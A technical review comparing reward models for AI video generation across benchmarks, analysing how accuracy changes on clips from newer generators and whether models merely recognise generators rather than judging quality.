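| Familiar generators | 40 | 36 | 60 | 36 | 72% |
| Unfamiliar generators | 80 | 64 | 20 | 10 | 74% |

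The model is worse on both kinds of pairs, but its overall accuracy is two points higher. Unfamiliarity alone would have lowered accuracy from 72% to 62%, while the easier mix of pairs alone would have raised it to 84%.

One way to check for differences in difficulty is to test other models on the same two sets. *Think, then Score* reports these accuracies.

| Model | DeScore's in-domain pairs | VideoGen-RewardBench, text alignment | Change |
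|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 64.2 | 72.2 | +8.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 49.2 | 56.4 | +7.2 |
| VisionReward | 57.1 | 61.1 | +4.0 |
| DeScore | 73.4 | 76.8 | +3.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 57.8 | 58.2 | +0.4 |
| VideoScore | 55.2 | 50.3 | −4.9 |
| VideoScore2 | 61.7 | 49.7 | −12.0 |

Four of the six other models also do better on VideoGen-RewardBench, and three of them gain more than DeScore. VideoReward is the most useful comparison because it was trained on every product that appears in DeScore's data. Its eight-point gain suggests that the benchmark pairs are easier, although some of the gain may come from its training data and the benchmark sharing labelling guidelines. DeScore's accuracy rises on the benchmark, but its lead over VideoReward shrinks from 9.2 points on DeScore's own pairs to 4.6, as one would expect if DeScore loses part of its advantage away from its own data.

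The results in *SoliReward* follow a similar pattern. On physics and deformation, VideoReward scores 54.4% on the in-house clips and 71.6% on the clips from other generators. It trained on neither set, so SoliReward's split into familiar and unfamiliar clips doesn't apply to it. VideoScore, VideoScore v1.1 and LiFT also score 5 to 9 points higher on the clips from other generators, while three other models score 2 to 8 points lower.

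These comparisons are only a rough guide to difficulty. SoliReward was apparently tested on a different number of pairs, because the other models' in-domain accuracies are all multiples of 0.05 percentage points, as they would be with 2,000 test pairs, and SoliReward's are not. SoliReward's gain is also uncertain, because a second table lists what appears to be the same model with the same in-domain accuracy of 78.48% but 81.43% on the new generators instead of 80.08%.

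### SoliReward's fall on text alignment

SoliReward's accuracy on fit with the prompt falls from 79.02% to 60.25% on the new generators. These are the same generators as in the physics test, so a model's accuracy on unfamiliar generators can be good on one dimension and poor on another.

It is hard to tell how much of this fall comes from harder pairs. VideoReward scores near chance on both text alignment tests (49.5% and 49.1%), so its results don't indicate which test is harder. The accuracy of VideoPhy, a model that judges physics and fit with the prompt, rises from 54.9% to 60.5%, which suggests that the new pairs aren't harder in general. But newer generators may depart from their prompts in subtler ways, which SoliReward may have had little chance to learn from its in-house clips.

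Larger versions of the model do better on the new generators, although their in-domain accuracy hardly changes.

| Model size | Physics and deformation: in domain | Physics and deformation: new generators | Text alignment: in domain | Text alignment: new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 76.25 | 77.65 | 77.48 | 58.45 |
| 8 billion | 78.48 | 81.43 | 79.02 | 63.46 |
| 14 billion | 78.57 | 81.71 | 78.83 | 65.29 |

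Text alignment accuracy rises by 1.4 points in domain from the smallest model to the largest, but by 6.8 points on new generators. The in-domain figures alone give little reason to use the larger model. Lian and colleagues consider out-of-distribution accuracy the better guide to a model's usefulness in training.

They also tried three simpler ways of getting a score from the model. On physics and deformation, the three were within 1.3 points of each other in domain, but the most accurate one there was the least accurate on new generators (73.6%, against 78.5% and 78.7% for the other two). On text alignment, two of the three fell from about 72% in domain to below 32% on new generators. These two gave many clips the same score, and the ties apparently counted as wrong.

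### What DeScore's ablation supports

*Think, then Score* argues that written reasoning helps a reward model generalise. DeScore's training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from human comparisons to score clips, using reasoning written by another model. The researchers hide this reasoning at random in some examples so that the score doesn't depend entirely on it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning improves the model's own reasoning, while the comparisons continue to train its scores.

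| Version | In-domain pairs | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench, text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no reasoning | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| First stage, with reasoning | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| First stage, reasoning sometimes hidden | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Generative version, which writes its verdict | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Both stages, no comparisons in the second | 69.1 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
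| Full DeScore | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

The version without reasoning also lacks the whole second stage, so the 17.9-point gap between 58.9% and 76.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench can't be attributed to reasoning alone. In the first two rows, which give the fairest comparison, adding reasoning raises accuracy by 2.7 points on the in-domain pairs, 5.1 on GenAI-Bench and 6.5 on VideoGen-RewardBench. The larger gains on the other two datasets support the argument, although easier pairs could also make an improvement look larger.

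The version without reasoning scores about 59% on all three tests, so its problem is low accuracy overall, not especially poor generalisation. VideoReward, which also writes no reasoning, reaches 72.2% on the same text alignment labels with a smaller model and about eight times as many training pairs. More data can evidently make up for much of what reasoning adds.

Good results on one out-of-distribution test don't guarantee good results on another. The generative version and the version without comparisons in its second stage score less than a point apart on the in-domain pairs, but the generative version is 5.7 points behind on GenAI-Bench and 6.4 points ahead on VideoGen-RewardBench.

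The ablation is therefore evidence of generalisation to new prompts and datasets, and the GenAI-Bench results extend this to different annotators and to unfamiliar generators, mostly older than those in training. The ablation provides no evidence about generators newer than those in DeScore's training data, because neither benchmark reports results for them separately.

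## What happens on clips from newer generators

The main evidence on newer generators comes from running the same reward models on two benchmarks. GenAI-Bench has short clips, mostly from early generators, while VideoGen-RewardBench has longer clips from twelve generators released in 2024. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in January 2025, and Li and colleagues repeated it with more models in October 2026. The accuracies below are for overall preference and exclude pairs that human raters judged to be ties.

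| Model | 2025: GenAI-Bench | 2025: VideoGen-RewardBench | Change | 2026: GenAI-Bench | 2026: VideoGen-RewardBench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore, version not stated | 71.69 | 50.22 | −21.5 | – | – | – |
| VideoScore v1.1 | – | – | – | 71.5 | 57.4 | −14.1 |
| PickScore | – | – | – | 74.1 | 62.6 | −11.5 |
| VideoScore v1 | – | – | – | 70.4 | 61.1 | −9.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | – | – | – | 80.8 | 74.5 | −6.3 |
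| VisionReward | 72.41 | 67.59 | −4.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 | −4.8 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | – | – | – | 80.5 | 77.5 | −3.0 |
| VideoScore2 | – | – | – | 68.5 | 67.7 | −0.8 |
| LiFT | 58.39 | 57.26 | −1.1 | 50.7 | 56.8 | +6.1 |
| VideoReward | 72.89 | 73.59 | +0.7 | 69.9 | 73.2 | +3.3 |

VisionReward scores 4.8 points lower on the newer benchmark than on the older one in both papers. VideoReward, which was trained mostly on clips made in 2024, does at least as well on the newer benchmark. The papers report different changes for VideoReward because Liu and colleagues used only its text alignment score on GenAI-Bench, while Li and colleagues presumably used all three of its scores on both benchmarks. If so, Li and colleagues' figure of +3.3 points is fairer, though it is close to GenAI-Bench's margin of error of about 2.5 points.

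LiFT's results on GenAI-Bench are harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.39%, while Li and colleagues report 50.7%. Liu and colleagues settled ties by coin flip, which pulls accuracy towards 50%, so the gap would be even wider without the ties. The two teams may have run different models, since Liu and colleagues describe LiFT's backbone as having 40 billion parameters and Li and colleagues describe it as having 13 billion.

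The ranking also depends on the benchmark. PickScore is third of the nine models on GenAI-Bench and sixth on VideoGen-RewardBench, while VideoReward rises from seventh to third. Someone who relied on GenAI-Bench would choose PickScore over VideoReward and get a model 10.6 points less accurate on the newer clips.

### Two measurements of VideoScore

VideoScore's accuracy on the older clips is nearly the same in both papers. On the newer clips, Liu and colleagues found it at chance, while Li and colleagues found it 7 to 11 points above chance, depending on the version.

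Part of the gap between a fall of 21 points and a fall of 9 may come from comparing different versions of the reward model. Liu and colleagues don't say which version they used, but their 71.69% on GenAI-Bench is closer to v1.1 (71.5%) than to v1 (70.4%). This is weak evidence, because the 1.1-point difference between the versions is only 14 pairs. If they did use v1.1, the gap is between falls of 21 and 14 points.

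The papers also used different numbers of pairs. The public release of VideoGen-RewardBench has about 1,200 fewer pairs than the original paper describes, and perhaps 1,000 of the missing pairs had a winner. Even if VideoScore v1.1 had been wrong on all of those, its accuracy would drop from 57.4% to 54.7%. Ties could also lower its accuracy by about 3 points, if v1.1 tied as often as it did on IsoVRBench (5% of pairs) and every tie counted as wrong. If both unlikely assumptions held, v1.1 would still score 52%.

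The remaining possible explanation is how the researchers fed clips to the model. Clips in VideoGen-RewardBench are about twice as long as those in GenAI-Bench, so sampling at a fixed rate produces twice as many frames. Li and colleagues found that with more than 16 frames, LiFT, an older model, has no room left in its input for the prompt and gives every clip the top score. A similar fault in the 2025 run of VideoScore would have made its scores useless on the long clips without affecting those on the short ones. In that run, VideoScore's accuracy was between 47.7% and 51.1% on all four sets of labels, as it would be if its scores contained no information.

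This is a guess, since a model that couldn't judge the newer clips would produce the same numbers. But the 2026 figures are the safer guide, because a processing error can easily lower accuracy to 50% and is unlikely to raise it to 61% on 21,000 pairs. If they are right, VideoScore loses 9 to 14 points on the newer benchmark and remains better than chance.

### Possible causes of the fall

Liu and colleagues attribute the falls in accuracy to the age of the training clips. They argue that reward models trained on clips from early generators miss fine detail and long movements, and give too much weight to glitches that are now much less common. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in several other ways.

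| Possible cause | Why accuracy could fall | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| longer clips | the model learned from clips of 1–3 seconds and now gets 4–6 seconds | cut the newer clips to 2 seconds and have people label them again |
| sharper clips | the model learned from small, blurry frames | shrink the newer clips and have people label them again |
| different faults | the faults that the model learned to penalise are gone, and others have replaced them | record which fault decided each human choice |
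| closer pairs | the two clips differ less, so any model makes more mistakes | collect several votes per pair and compare pairs with equal agreement |
| different annotators | website visitors and trained annotators may prefer different clips | have the same people label samples from both benchmarks |

The first table therefore doesn't show that generator age caused the drops. Other results from the same two papers narrow down the possible causes a little.

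Harder pairs or noisier labels would lower every model's accuracy, so they can't alone explain why VideoReward's rises on the newer benchmark while PickScore's falls by 11.5 points. VideoReward has an advantage because its training labels and the benchmark's follow the same guidelines, but that can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues trained IsoVRM-Q2 with VideoReward's architecture but no human labels, using only clips from the Wan family of generators and deliberately worsened versions of them. It also does better on the newer benchmark, with 71.5% against 67.9% on GenAI-Bench.

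Both models were trained on clips several seconds long, so the newer benchmark may be closer to their training data. The number of frames may also matter. VideoReward samples two frames per second, which gives it four or five frames of a GenAI-Bench clip and eight to twelve of a newer one. Four frames are too few to judge motion. On pairs where one clip stutters, Li and colleagues raised VideoReward's accuracy by 24.6 points when they went from four frames to the best setting. Its lower score on GenAI-Bench might therefore have little to do with early generators.

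The training method seems to matter less. VideoScore was trained on ratings of single clips, and Liu and colleagues trained a version of their own model the same way. That version scored 71.13% on GenAI-Bench and 70.16% on VideoGen-RewardBench, so training on ratings doesn't by itself cause a large drop in accuracy.

PickScore provides a check on the idea that reward models learn outdated video faults. It was trained on people's choices between AI-generated still images and scores each frame separately, so it never learned any faults in motion. Yet it loses more accuracy on newer clips than VideoScore v1 does. One possible reason is that sharper frames may look unlike the images it was trained on. Another is that movement matters more in longer clips, and PickScore can't take movement into account.

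### How much closer pairs could explain

Reward models can lose accuracy when the clips in a pair are closer in quality, by about as much as VideoScore lost in the 2026 measurement (9.3 or 14.1 points). Li and colleagues tested this with pairs of clips that had the same prompt, generator and starting noise but different numbers of denoising steps. The better clip always had 50 steps, and the worse clip had either 8 or 16. Eight of nine reward models were 7.4 to 14.2 points less accurate when the worse clip had 16 steps than when it had 8.

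The pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench may not be closer in quality than those in GenAI-Bench. People called 17% of them ties, compared with 33% in GenAI-Bench, which suggests that they are less close. This comparison is rough because GenAI-Arena visitors could also vote that both clips were bad. The generators in VideoGen-RewardBench also differ widely, with Kling 1.5 winning 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 only 16.8%. VR-Thinker reached 80.5% accuracy on overall preference, so at least that share of the labels is predictable. The benchmark may have more close pairs of a particular kind, such as those between two good generators with different weaknesses, but nobody has measured this.

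Results on clips from 2025 also suggest that reward models trained on newer clips are not always more accurate on newer generators. In three parts of IsoVRBench, the better clip comes from Wan2.2's 14-billion-parameter model and the worse one from a smaller Wan model. All of these generators are newer than any in VideoGen-RewardBench, and the clips last about five seconds. Averaged over the three parts, excluding model ties, VideoScore v1 is right on 80.6% of pairs and PickScore on 81.3%. VideoReward, which was trained on newer clips, is right on only 72.5%.

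On one of these parts, where the worse clip comes from Wan's five-billion-parameter model, the ranking of the nine reward models is the same as on GenAI-Bench. The clips in the two tests differ in period and length, but in both tests people may be comparing a generally good clip with a generally poor one. VideoScore and PickScore can evidently judge such pairs when the clips are recent, so something more specific than the generators' release year must explain why they do poorly on VideoGen-RewardBench.

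Liu and colleagues give a more specific explanation for VisionReward. They say it struggles with the sharper images and smoother motion of newer clips, and cite its low accuracy on visual quality and motion quality. But GenAI-Bench has no labels for those dimensions, so there is no earlier accuracy to show whether VisionReward got worse on them.

### A test that changes only the generators

For a cleaner test, researchers would give the same prompts to a group of early generators and a group of recent ones, and pair clips only within each group. They would cut every clip to the same length and convert it to the same size and frame rate. The same annotators would label all the pairs in random order, under the same instructions, so that a change in labeling wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the reward model's accuracy.

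Pair difficulty is the hardest thing to match. Researchers could have five people vote on each pair, then compare a model's accuracy on early and recent pairs where all five agreed, and separately on pairs where four did. If accuracy is lower on recent pairs at the same level of agreement, the model is worse at judging recent clips. If accuracy is equal at each level but lower overall, the drop comes from the recent pairs being closer. Both results would be useful, because a reward model used on recent clips has to judge the closer pairs too.

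The test should include some reward models trained on clips from early generators and some trained on clips from recent ones. If generator age matters the way Liu and colleagues suggest, each group should lose accuracy on the clips the other was trained on. If both groups lose accuracy on the recent clips, those clips are harder to judge for some other reason.

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% with 80% probability would take about 1,400 decided pairs per group, with no clip in more than one pair. That is more than GenAI-Bench has in total but a small fraction of VideoGen-RewardBench. Most of the cost would come from the repeated votes.

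Converting the clips removes differences in length and sharpness, which are among newer generators' improvements, so the test leaves out part of what has changed. A second round with the original clips would show how much those differences affect the results.

### PAVRM on HunyuanVideo and Veo 3

*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests a reward model, PAVRM, across generators. PAVRM is built from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. A generator such as Wan2.1 removes noise from a compressed form of the video, called a latent. PAVRM passes a latent through the first eight blocks of Wan2.1's network and turns the result into a score. It can score a clip that is still partly noise, so researchers can correct a generator early in the denoising process.

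Mi and colleagues trained PAVRM on about 23,500 clips of people. Wan2.1 generated each clip from a starting image and a caption. Annotators rated whether the motion obeyed physics and whether bodies or objects were deformed. Clips that passed both checks became good examples, clips that clearly failed both became bad examples, and the researchers discarded the rest. Accuracy here is the share of single clips that the model correctly labels good or bad, so it isn't comparable with accuracy on preference pairs, and the chance level depends on the proportion of good clips.

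The researchers tested PAVRM across generators on clips from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 that annotators had checked for deformed bodies. They compared a version trained on Wan2.1 clips with one trained on clips from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3. The noise level in the table runs from 0, a finished clip, to 1, pure noise. The second column shows how a version trained on Wan2.1 clips performs on Wan2.1 clips.

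| Noise level | Wan2.1-trained, on Wan2.1 clips | Wan2.1-trained, on HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 | Trained and tested on HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 83.4 | 70 | 77 | 7 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 85.0 | 72 | 86 | 14 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 84.7 | 73 | 89 | 16 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 84.4 | 76 | 89 | 13 |
| 0.8–1 | 83.4 | 81 | 87 | 6 |
| Average | 84.2 | 74.4 | 85.6 | 11.2 |

Training on clips from a different generator than the test clips lowers accuracy by 11.2 points on average. The last two columns of accuracies come from the same clips, and both versions of PAVRM are built on Wan2.1, so neither easier clips nor a better-suited network can explain the gap. Differences in the training labels might explain some of it. The Wan2.1 labels combine physics and deformity, while the test covers only deformity. The version trained on HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 presumably learned from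 labels that match the test.

The test also provides little evidence about how a generator's age affects accuracy. Veo 3 is newer than Wan2.1, but HunyuanVideo is older, and the paper reports only the combined accuracy on clips from the two. The test is still evidence that a reward model can lose accuracy on unfamiliar generators.

Mi and colleagues report that accuracy on Wan2.1 clips is slightly higher at middle noise levels than at either end, while accuracy on other generators' clips rises steadily with noise, from 70% to 81%. They explain this with generator "fingerprints", the fine textures and typical faults that mark a clip as coming from a particular generator. Nearly finished clips are full of these details, and a model trained on Wan2.1 learns to depend on them. Heavy noise hides the details but leaves the rough layout, so a badly deformed body is still visible whichever generator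 made the clip.

The last two columns don't support this explanation very well. The version trained on HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 also does better with more noise, rising from 77% to 87%, although the fingerprints in these clips are familiar to it. If unfamiliar fingerprints were the main problem, the gap caused by training on the wrong generator should be widest for clean clips and shrink as noise increases. Instead, the gap is 7 points for nearly clean clips, 6 for the noisiest, and widest at the noise levels in between.

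The high accuracy on very noisy clips is odd, because at a noise level of 0.9 the clip makes up only a tenth of the mixture. But PAVRM also receives the prompt and the starting image, so it may have learned which scenes usually go wrong. A crowd of dancers, for example, would be more likely to go wrong than a single face with any generator.

All ten accuracies on the HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 clips are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 clips. If so, each accuracy has a margin of error of 6 to 9 points. The average gap is probably real because it is in the same direction at all five noise levels, but the differences between levels could easily be due to chance.

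### Established reward models on clips from 2025

Researchers have tested several well-known reward models on generators from 2025, though not with the kind of labels used in VideoGen-RewardBench.

| Test | Generators | Labels | Main models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoVRBench | Wan2.1, Wan2.2 | set by construction, with a human check | VideoReward, VisionReward, VideoScore, UnifiedReward, PickScore, LiFT |
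| SoliReward's test on new generators | Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Veo 3, Seedance 1.0 | pass or fail | SoliReward, VideoReward, VideoScore, LiFT |
| PAVRM's main test | Wan2.1 | good or bad | PAVRM, VideoReward, VideoPhy |
| WorldRewardBench | Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Seedance 2.0 and others | ratings turned into pairs | general-purpose judges |
| WorldJen | Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and others | votes on pairs | Gemini 3 Flash |

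VideoReward appears in the first three tests. On Wan2.1 clips, Mi and colleagues report 78.83% for its motion quality score, against 84.18% for PAVRM.

VideoReward's 78.83% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. VideoReward outputs a score, so the researchers had to choose a threshold above which a clip counted as good, and they chose the one that gave the highest accuracy on the test clips. A low enough threshold counts every clip as good, so even a model with uninformative scores would reach an accuracy equal to the share of good clips. The paper doesn't give that share, but PAVRM classified 74% of a related set of Wan2.1 clips as good. If the test set is similar, VideoReward is only about 5 points more accurate than labeling every clip good.

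None of these tests compares an established model's performance on clips from 2024 and 2025 with the labels held constant. They show that the models still work to some extent on newer clips, but not whether they work less well than on older ones.

### Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0

WorldRewardBench, the preference set published with *WorldReasonBench*, has 5,969 pairs from 1,432 clips made by still newer generators. The closed generators are Sora 2, Veo 3.1 Fast, Seedance 2.0, Kling and Wan 2.6, and the open ones include Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5. Each generator received a starting image and a question or instruction, for example to show what happens when someone pulls away a tablecloth. Fifteen trained annotators rated the clips from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and appearance. The researchers combined each clip's ratings into a total, giving reasoning the most weight,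 and derived the pairs from the totals.

All the models tested on these pairs are general-purpose ones prompted to act as judges; VideoReward, VisionReward, VideoScore and UnifiedReward were not tested. When the models compared two clips directly, with human ties excluded, Qwen3.5-9B was right on 74.35% of pairs, Qwen3.5-27B on 73.05%, GPT-5.4 on 71.36% and Gemini 3.1 Flash on 62.99%. These percentages are similar to those on VideoGen-RewardBench but measure something different. Here, a clip in which the plates fly off with the tablecloth should lose even if it is beautiful.

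The pairs are also harder than a random selection would be. The researchers kept every pair whose total scores differed by 1.5 points or less but discarded half of the others, mostly those with the largest gaps. Their judge was right on 89.1% of pairs with a gap above 1.5 and on 47.5% of those with a gap of at most 0.5. The second group includes human ties, so 47.5% isn't necessarily as bad as guessing. If the judge was Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 67.7% with ties included, keeping all the pairs would have raised that to about 72% with the same generators, annotators and judge.

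The paper has no table of accuracy by generator, but its rankings show where the judge goes wrong. The researchers calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, from all the comparisons, once using the human labels and once using the judge's verdicts.

| Generator | Human rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1471 | 1183 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1253 | 1151 |
| Kling | 1240 | 1142 |
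| Wan 2.6 | 1211 | 1130 |
| Sora 2, 8-second clips | 1118 | 1222 |
| Sora 2, 12-second clips | 1109 | 1217 |

The human ratings imply that Seedance 2.0 beats the shorter Sora 2 clips in about 88% of decided comparisons, while the judge's ratings imply 44%. Both sets of ratings place all the closed generators above all the open ones, so the judge gets the large differences right. It fails among the best generators, which are the ones someone choosing a generator today would want to compare.

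The researchers give two reasons. The first is that the judge gets eight frames from every clip, whatever its length. A long Sora 2 clip therefore shows it more events, which it seems to treat as evidence of better reasoning, while the smoother movement in Seedance 2.0's clips is lost between frames. The second is that pairs of Seedance 2.0 and Sora 2 clips are often close, and the judge is weak on close pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the human ratings, which average 3.8 out of 5 for Seedance 2.0 and about 2.6 for Sora 2. The pairs are mostly not close, so the number of frames is the more likely explanation. If so, the same problem could affect any reward model that samples a fixed number of frames, as generators produce longer clips.

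In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) collected votes on another set of recent clips. They gave 50 prompts to six generators, among them Veo 3.1 Fast, Kling 2.6 Pro and LTX-2, and formed all 750 possible pairs. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes without knowing which generator had made which clip. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. It answered ten questions about each clip for each of up to 16 dimensions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

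The judge ranked the six generators in the same order as people did, which a random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of doing. But ranking generators is much easier than picking the better clip in each pair, because each generator's rating is based on 250 comparisons, so many individual mistakes can cancel out. A judge that was right on just 60% of pairs might well get the order right if its mistakes didn't favour any one generator.

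Disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy a reward model can reach on such pairs, and these annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. If they voted independently, a model that always predicted the more popular clip would match between 67% and 79% of single votes. It would match 79% if all pairs were equally difficult, and 67% if annotators were unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model with 70% accuracy on single votes could therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or as much as 9 points below it.

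Inbasekar and colleagues have released the clips and the votes, so anyone can test VideoReward or VisionReward on them. With 750 pairs, the margin of error would be at least 3 points, so the test could detect a drop as large as VideoScore's but could not reliably detect one as small as VisionReward's.

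## Whether a model judges the clip or recognises its generator

If one generator usually wins, a reward model can match many human labels by recognising that generator's clips and scoring them higher, without judging their quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 wins about 81% of its comparisons, so a model that gives high scores to any clip that looks like Kling's will be right on most of those pairs.

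The shortcut fails when all the clips come from one generator, as they normally do when someone uses a reward model. A reward model that only recognises generators can't help a person choose the best of eight clips from the same generator.

### Predicting labels from the generators' names

Li and colleagues measured how accurate this shortcut could be on three of the usual test sets. Their predictor uses only the names of the two generators in a pair, not the clips, and picks the generator that has won more often against the other. To avoid using a pair's own label, they used five-fold cross-validation, dividing each test set into five parts and predicting the labels in each part from the win counts in the other four.

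Suppose a test has 300 decided pairs from three invented generators, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

| Pairing | Pairs | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Alder and Cedar | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Birch and Cedar | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Each part has 60 pairs. If the wins are spread evenly, Alder beats Birch 64 to 16 and Cedar 72 to 8 in the other 240 pairs, and Birch beats Cedar 56 to 24. The predictor therefore always picks Alder over the other two and Birch over Cedar. It is right on 80 + 90 + 70 = 240 of the 300 pairs, or 80%.

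One hypothetical reward model gives every Alder clip a 3, every Birch clip a 2 and every Cedar clip a 1. Another judges the clips themselves and is right in three out of four comparisons, whichever generator made the preferred clip.

| Model | Usual winner won (240 pairs) | Upsets (60 pairs) | All 300 pairs | Two clips from Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the generator | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50%, by coin flip |
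| Judges the clip | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75%, if these pairs are no harder |

The benchmark ranks the first model higher, although it is useless for choosing between two clips from Alder.

On the real test sets, the names alone predict about three quarters of the labels.

| Test set | Generators | Decided pairs | Names only | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 20,997 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
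| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 1,270 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| VBench-2.0, four dimensions | 4 | 2,494 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 |

Generator names predict human preferences more accurately than eight of the nine reward models on VideoGen-RewardBench and all nine on VBench-2.0. On GenAI-Bench, they are more accurate than six of the models, as accurate as PickScore, and less accurate than the two UnifiedReward models.

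The VBench-2.0 figure covers only four of that benchmark's 18 dimensions, and the generator that usually wins varies by dimension. In Zheng and colleagues' human win ratios, with ties counted as half a win, CogVideoX-1.5 wins 5% of its comparisons on human anatomy but 65% on complex plot. A single ranking of the four generators would therefore be less accurate on the whole benchmark. If the overall win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking would be right on roughly 66% of pairs, which is still higher than VideoReward's 56.3% on all 11,029 decided pairs.

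### How much the comparison proves

The names-only predictor learns from the benchmark's own labels, an advantage that no reward model in the table had. VideoReward could have learned a ranking of the generators only from its own training pairs, and those pairs included clips from at most six of the 12 generators in VideoGen-RewardBench.

A rough calculation suggests that a memorised ranking of generators could not explain VideoReward's score of 73.2%. Twelve generators make 66 pairings. If six generators were familiar, 15 pairings would be between two familiar ones, 36 would include one, and 15 would include none. A ranking that was right on 77.4% of the first group, with coin flips for the rest, would reach 56% overall. Even with the same 77.4% accuracy on pairings that included only one familiar generator, it would reach only 71%. VideoReward must therefore be responding to something more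 than the identity of generators it has seen before. It could have learned what clips from strong generators tend to look like, and that may carry over to new generators, but such a shortcut is hard to distinguish from judging quality.

The other problem is that a better generator's clips often are better, so favouring them isn't evidence that a reward model recognises the generator. If people prefer Kling 1.5's clips 81% of the time because the clips are better, a perfect judge would also prefer them 81% of the time.

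Upsets, the pairs in which the usual winner lost, are much more informative. They make up 22.6% of the decided pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench. VideoReward's published accuracy of 73.2% could mean that it is right equally often on upsets and other pairs, or that it is right on none of the upsets and 94.6% of the rest. The benchmark's public files name both generators in every pair, so anyone with a model's scores could work out which is closer to the truth.

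A model that is more accurate than picking the usual winner by generator name must get some upsets right, meaning pairs where the usual loser won. UnifiedReward-Flex is right on 80.8% of GenAI-Bench pairs, 6.7 points more than that method. Even if it were right every time the usual winner won, it would have to be right on at least a quarter of the upsets to score that high.

VideoReward could have learned the shortcut. Liu and colleagues always paired clips from two different generators in its training data, so telling generators apart could help on every decided pair and never hurt. The clips also contain simple clues to their origin. VideoReward takes two frames per second, and Dreamina was the only training generator with six-second clips, so only its clips gave 12 frames. Pika 1.0 was the only one with three-second clips, and Gen-3 was the only one with 5:3 frames, a shape that VideoReward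 preserves when it resizes them. Whether VideoReward uses any of these clues is unknown. An easy test would be to trim and crop the clips in each pair to the same length and shape, then check whether its accuracy falls.

### VideoReward's ranking of four generators

Li and colleagues go further and argue that VideoReward does take the shortcut of recognising the generator on VBench-2.0. They compared each generator's win rate according to people with its win rate according to VideoReward's scores. The table adds the clip formats that Zheng and colleagues list.

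| Generator | Clip length | Frame size | Frames per second | Wins, people | Wins, VideoReward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.6 | 10.0 s | 720 × 1280 | 24 | 64.6% | 70.9% | +6.3 |
| Sora | 5.0 s | 480 × 854 | 30 | 61.9% | 47.9% | −14.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 5.3 s | 720 × 1280 | 24 | 47.6% | 41.1% | −6.5 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 10.1 s | 768 × 1360 | 16 | 28.1% | 40.9% | +12.8 |

They attribute this to VideoReward's familiarity with some of the generators. It overrates Kling and CogVideo, which they count as part of its training data, and underrates Sora and HunyuanVideo, which they count as absent from it. They add that such a pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

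But CogVideo wasn't in the training data. Liu and colleagues list 12 training generators, and Kling (versions 1.0 and 1.5) is the only one of these four products among them. The mistake seems to come from confusing VideoReward's training data with VideoGen-RewardBench, the separate test set, which does include CogVideo.

After this correction, the pattern disappears. VideoReward overrates one familiar generator by 6.3 points and an unfamiliar one, CogVideo, by 12.8 points, and it underrates the other two. Familiarity can't explain the overrating of CogVideo.

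Li and colleagues also note that VideoReward's win rate for CogVideo, 40.9%, is close to CogVideo's 44.8% in VideoGen-RewardBench, as if the model had memorised the earlier result. But VideoReward was never trained on that result. Win rates also depend on the opponents, and the 44.8% comes from a field of 12 generators, while the 40.9% comes from a field of four.

Low accuracy explains part of the table. Random scores would give every generator a 50% win rate, and a model that is right on only 56.3% of pairs is close to random. This raises CogVideo's win rate and lowers Sora's toward 50%, and could account for most of both differences. It doesn't explain why the win rates of Kling and HunyuanVideo move away from 50%.

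Clip length matches the split between overrated and underrated generators as well as familiarity was supposed to. The two overrated generators made clips of about ten seconds and the two underrated ones made clips of about five, while VideoReward was trained on clips of three to six seconds. VideoReward also tends to overrate a generator more when its clips have larger frames or fewer frames per second. The prompts differed too, because Zheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite them in more detail for every generator except Sora. With only four generators, it is easy to find a property that matches the errors.

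The results still show that VideoReward does badly on this benchmark and that its errors are spread unevenly across the generators. On the four dimensions in the names-only test, it performs at chance and ranks last of the nine reward models. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, it is right on about 58% of the remaining pairs. It rates Sora far lower than people do but ranks the four generators in the same order, although HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-1.5 are almost level.

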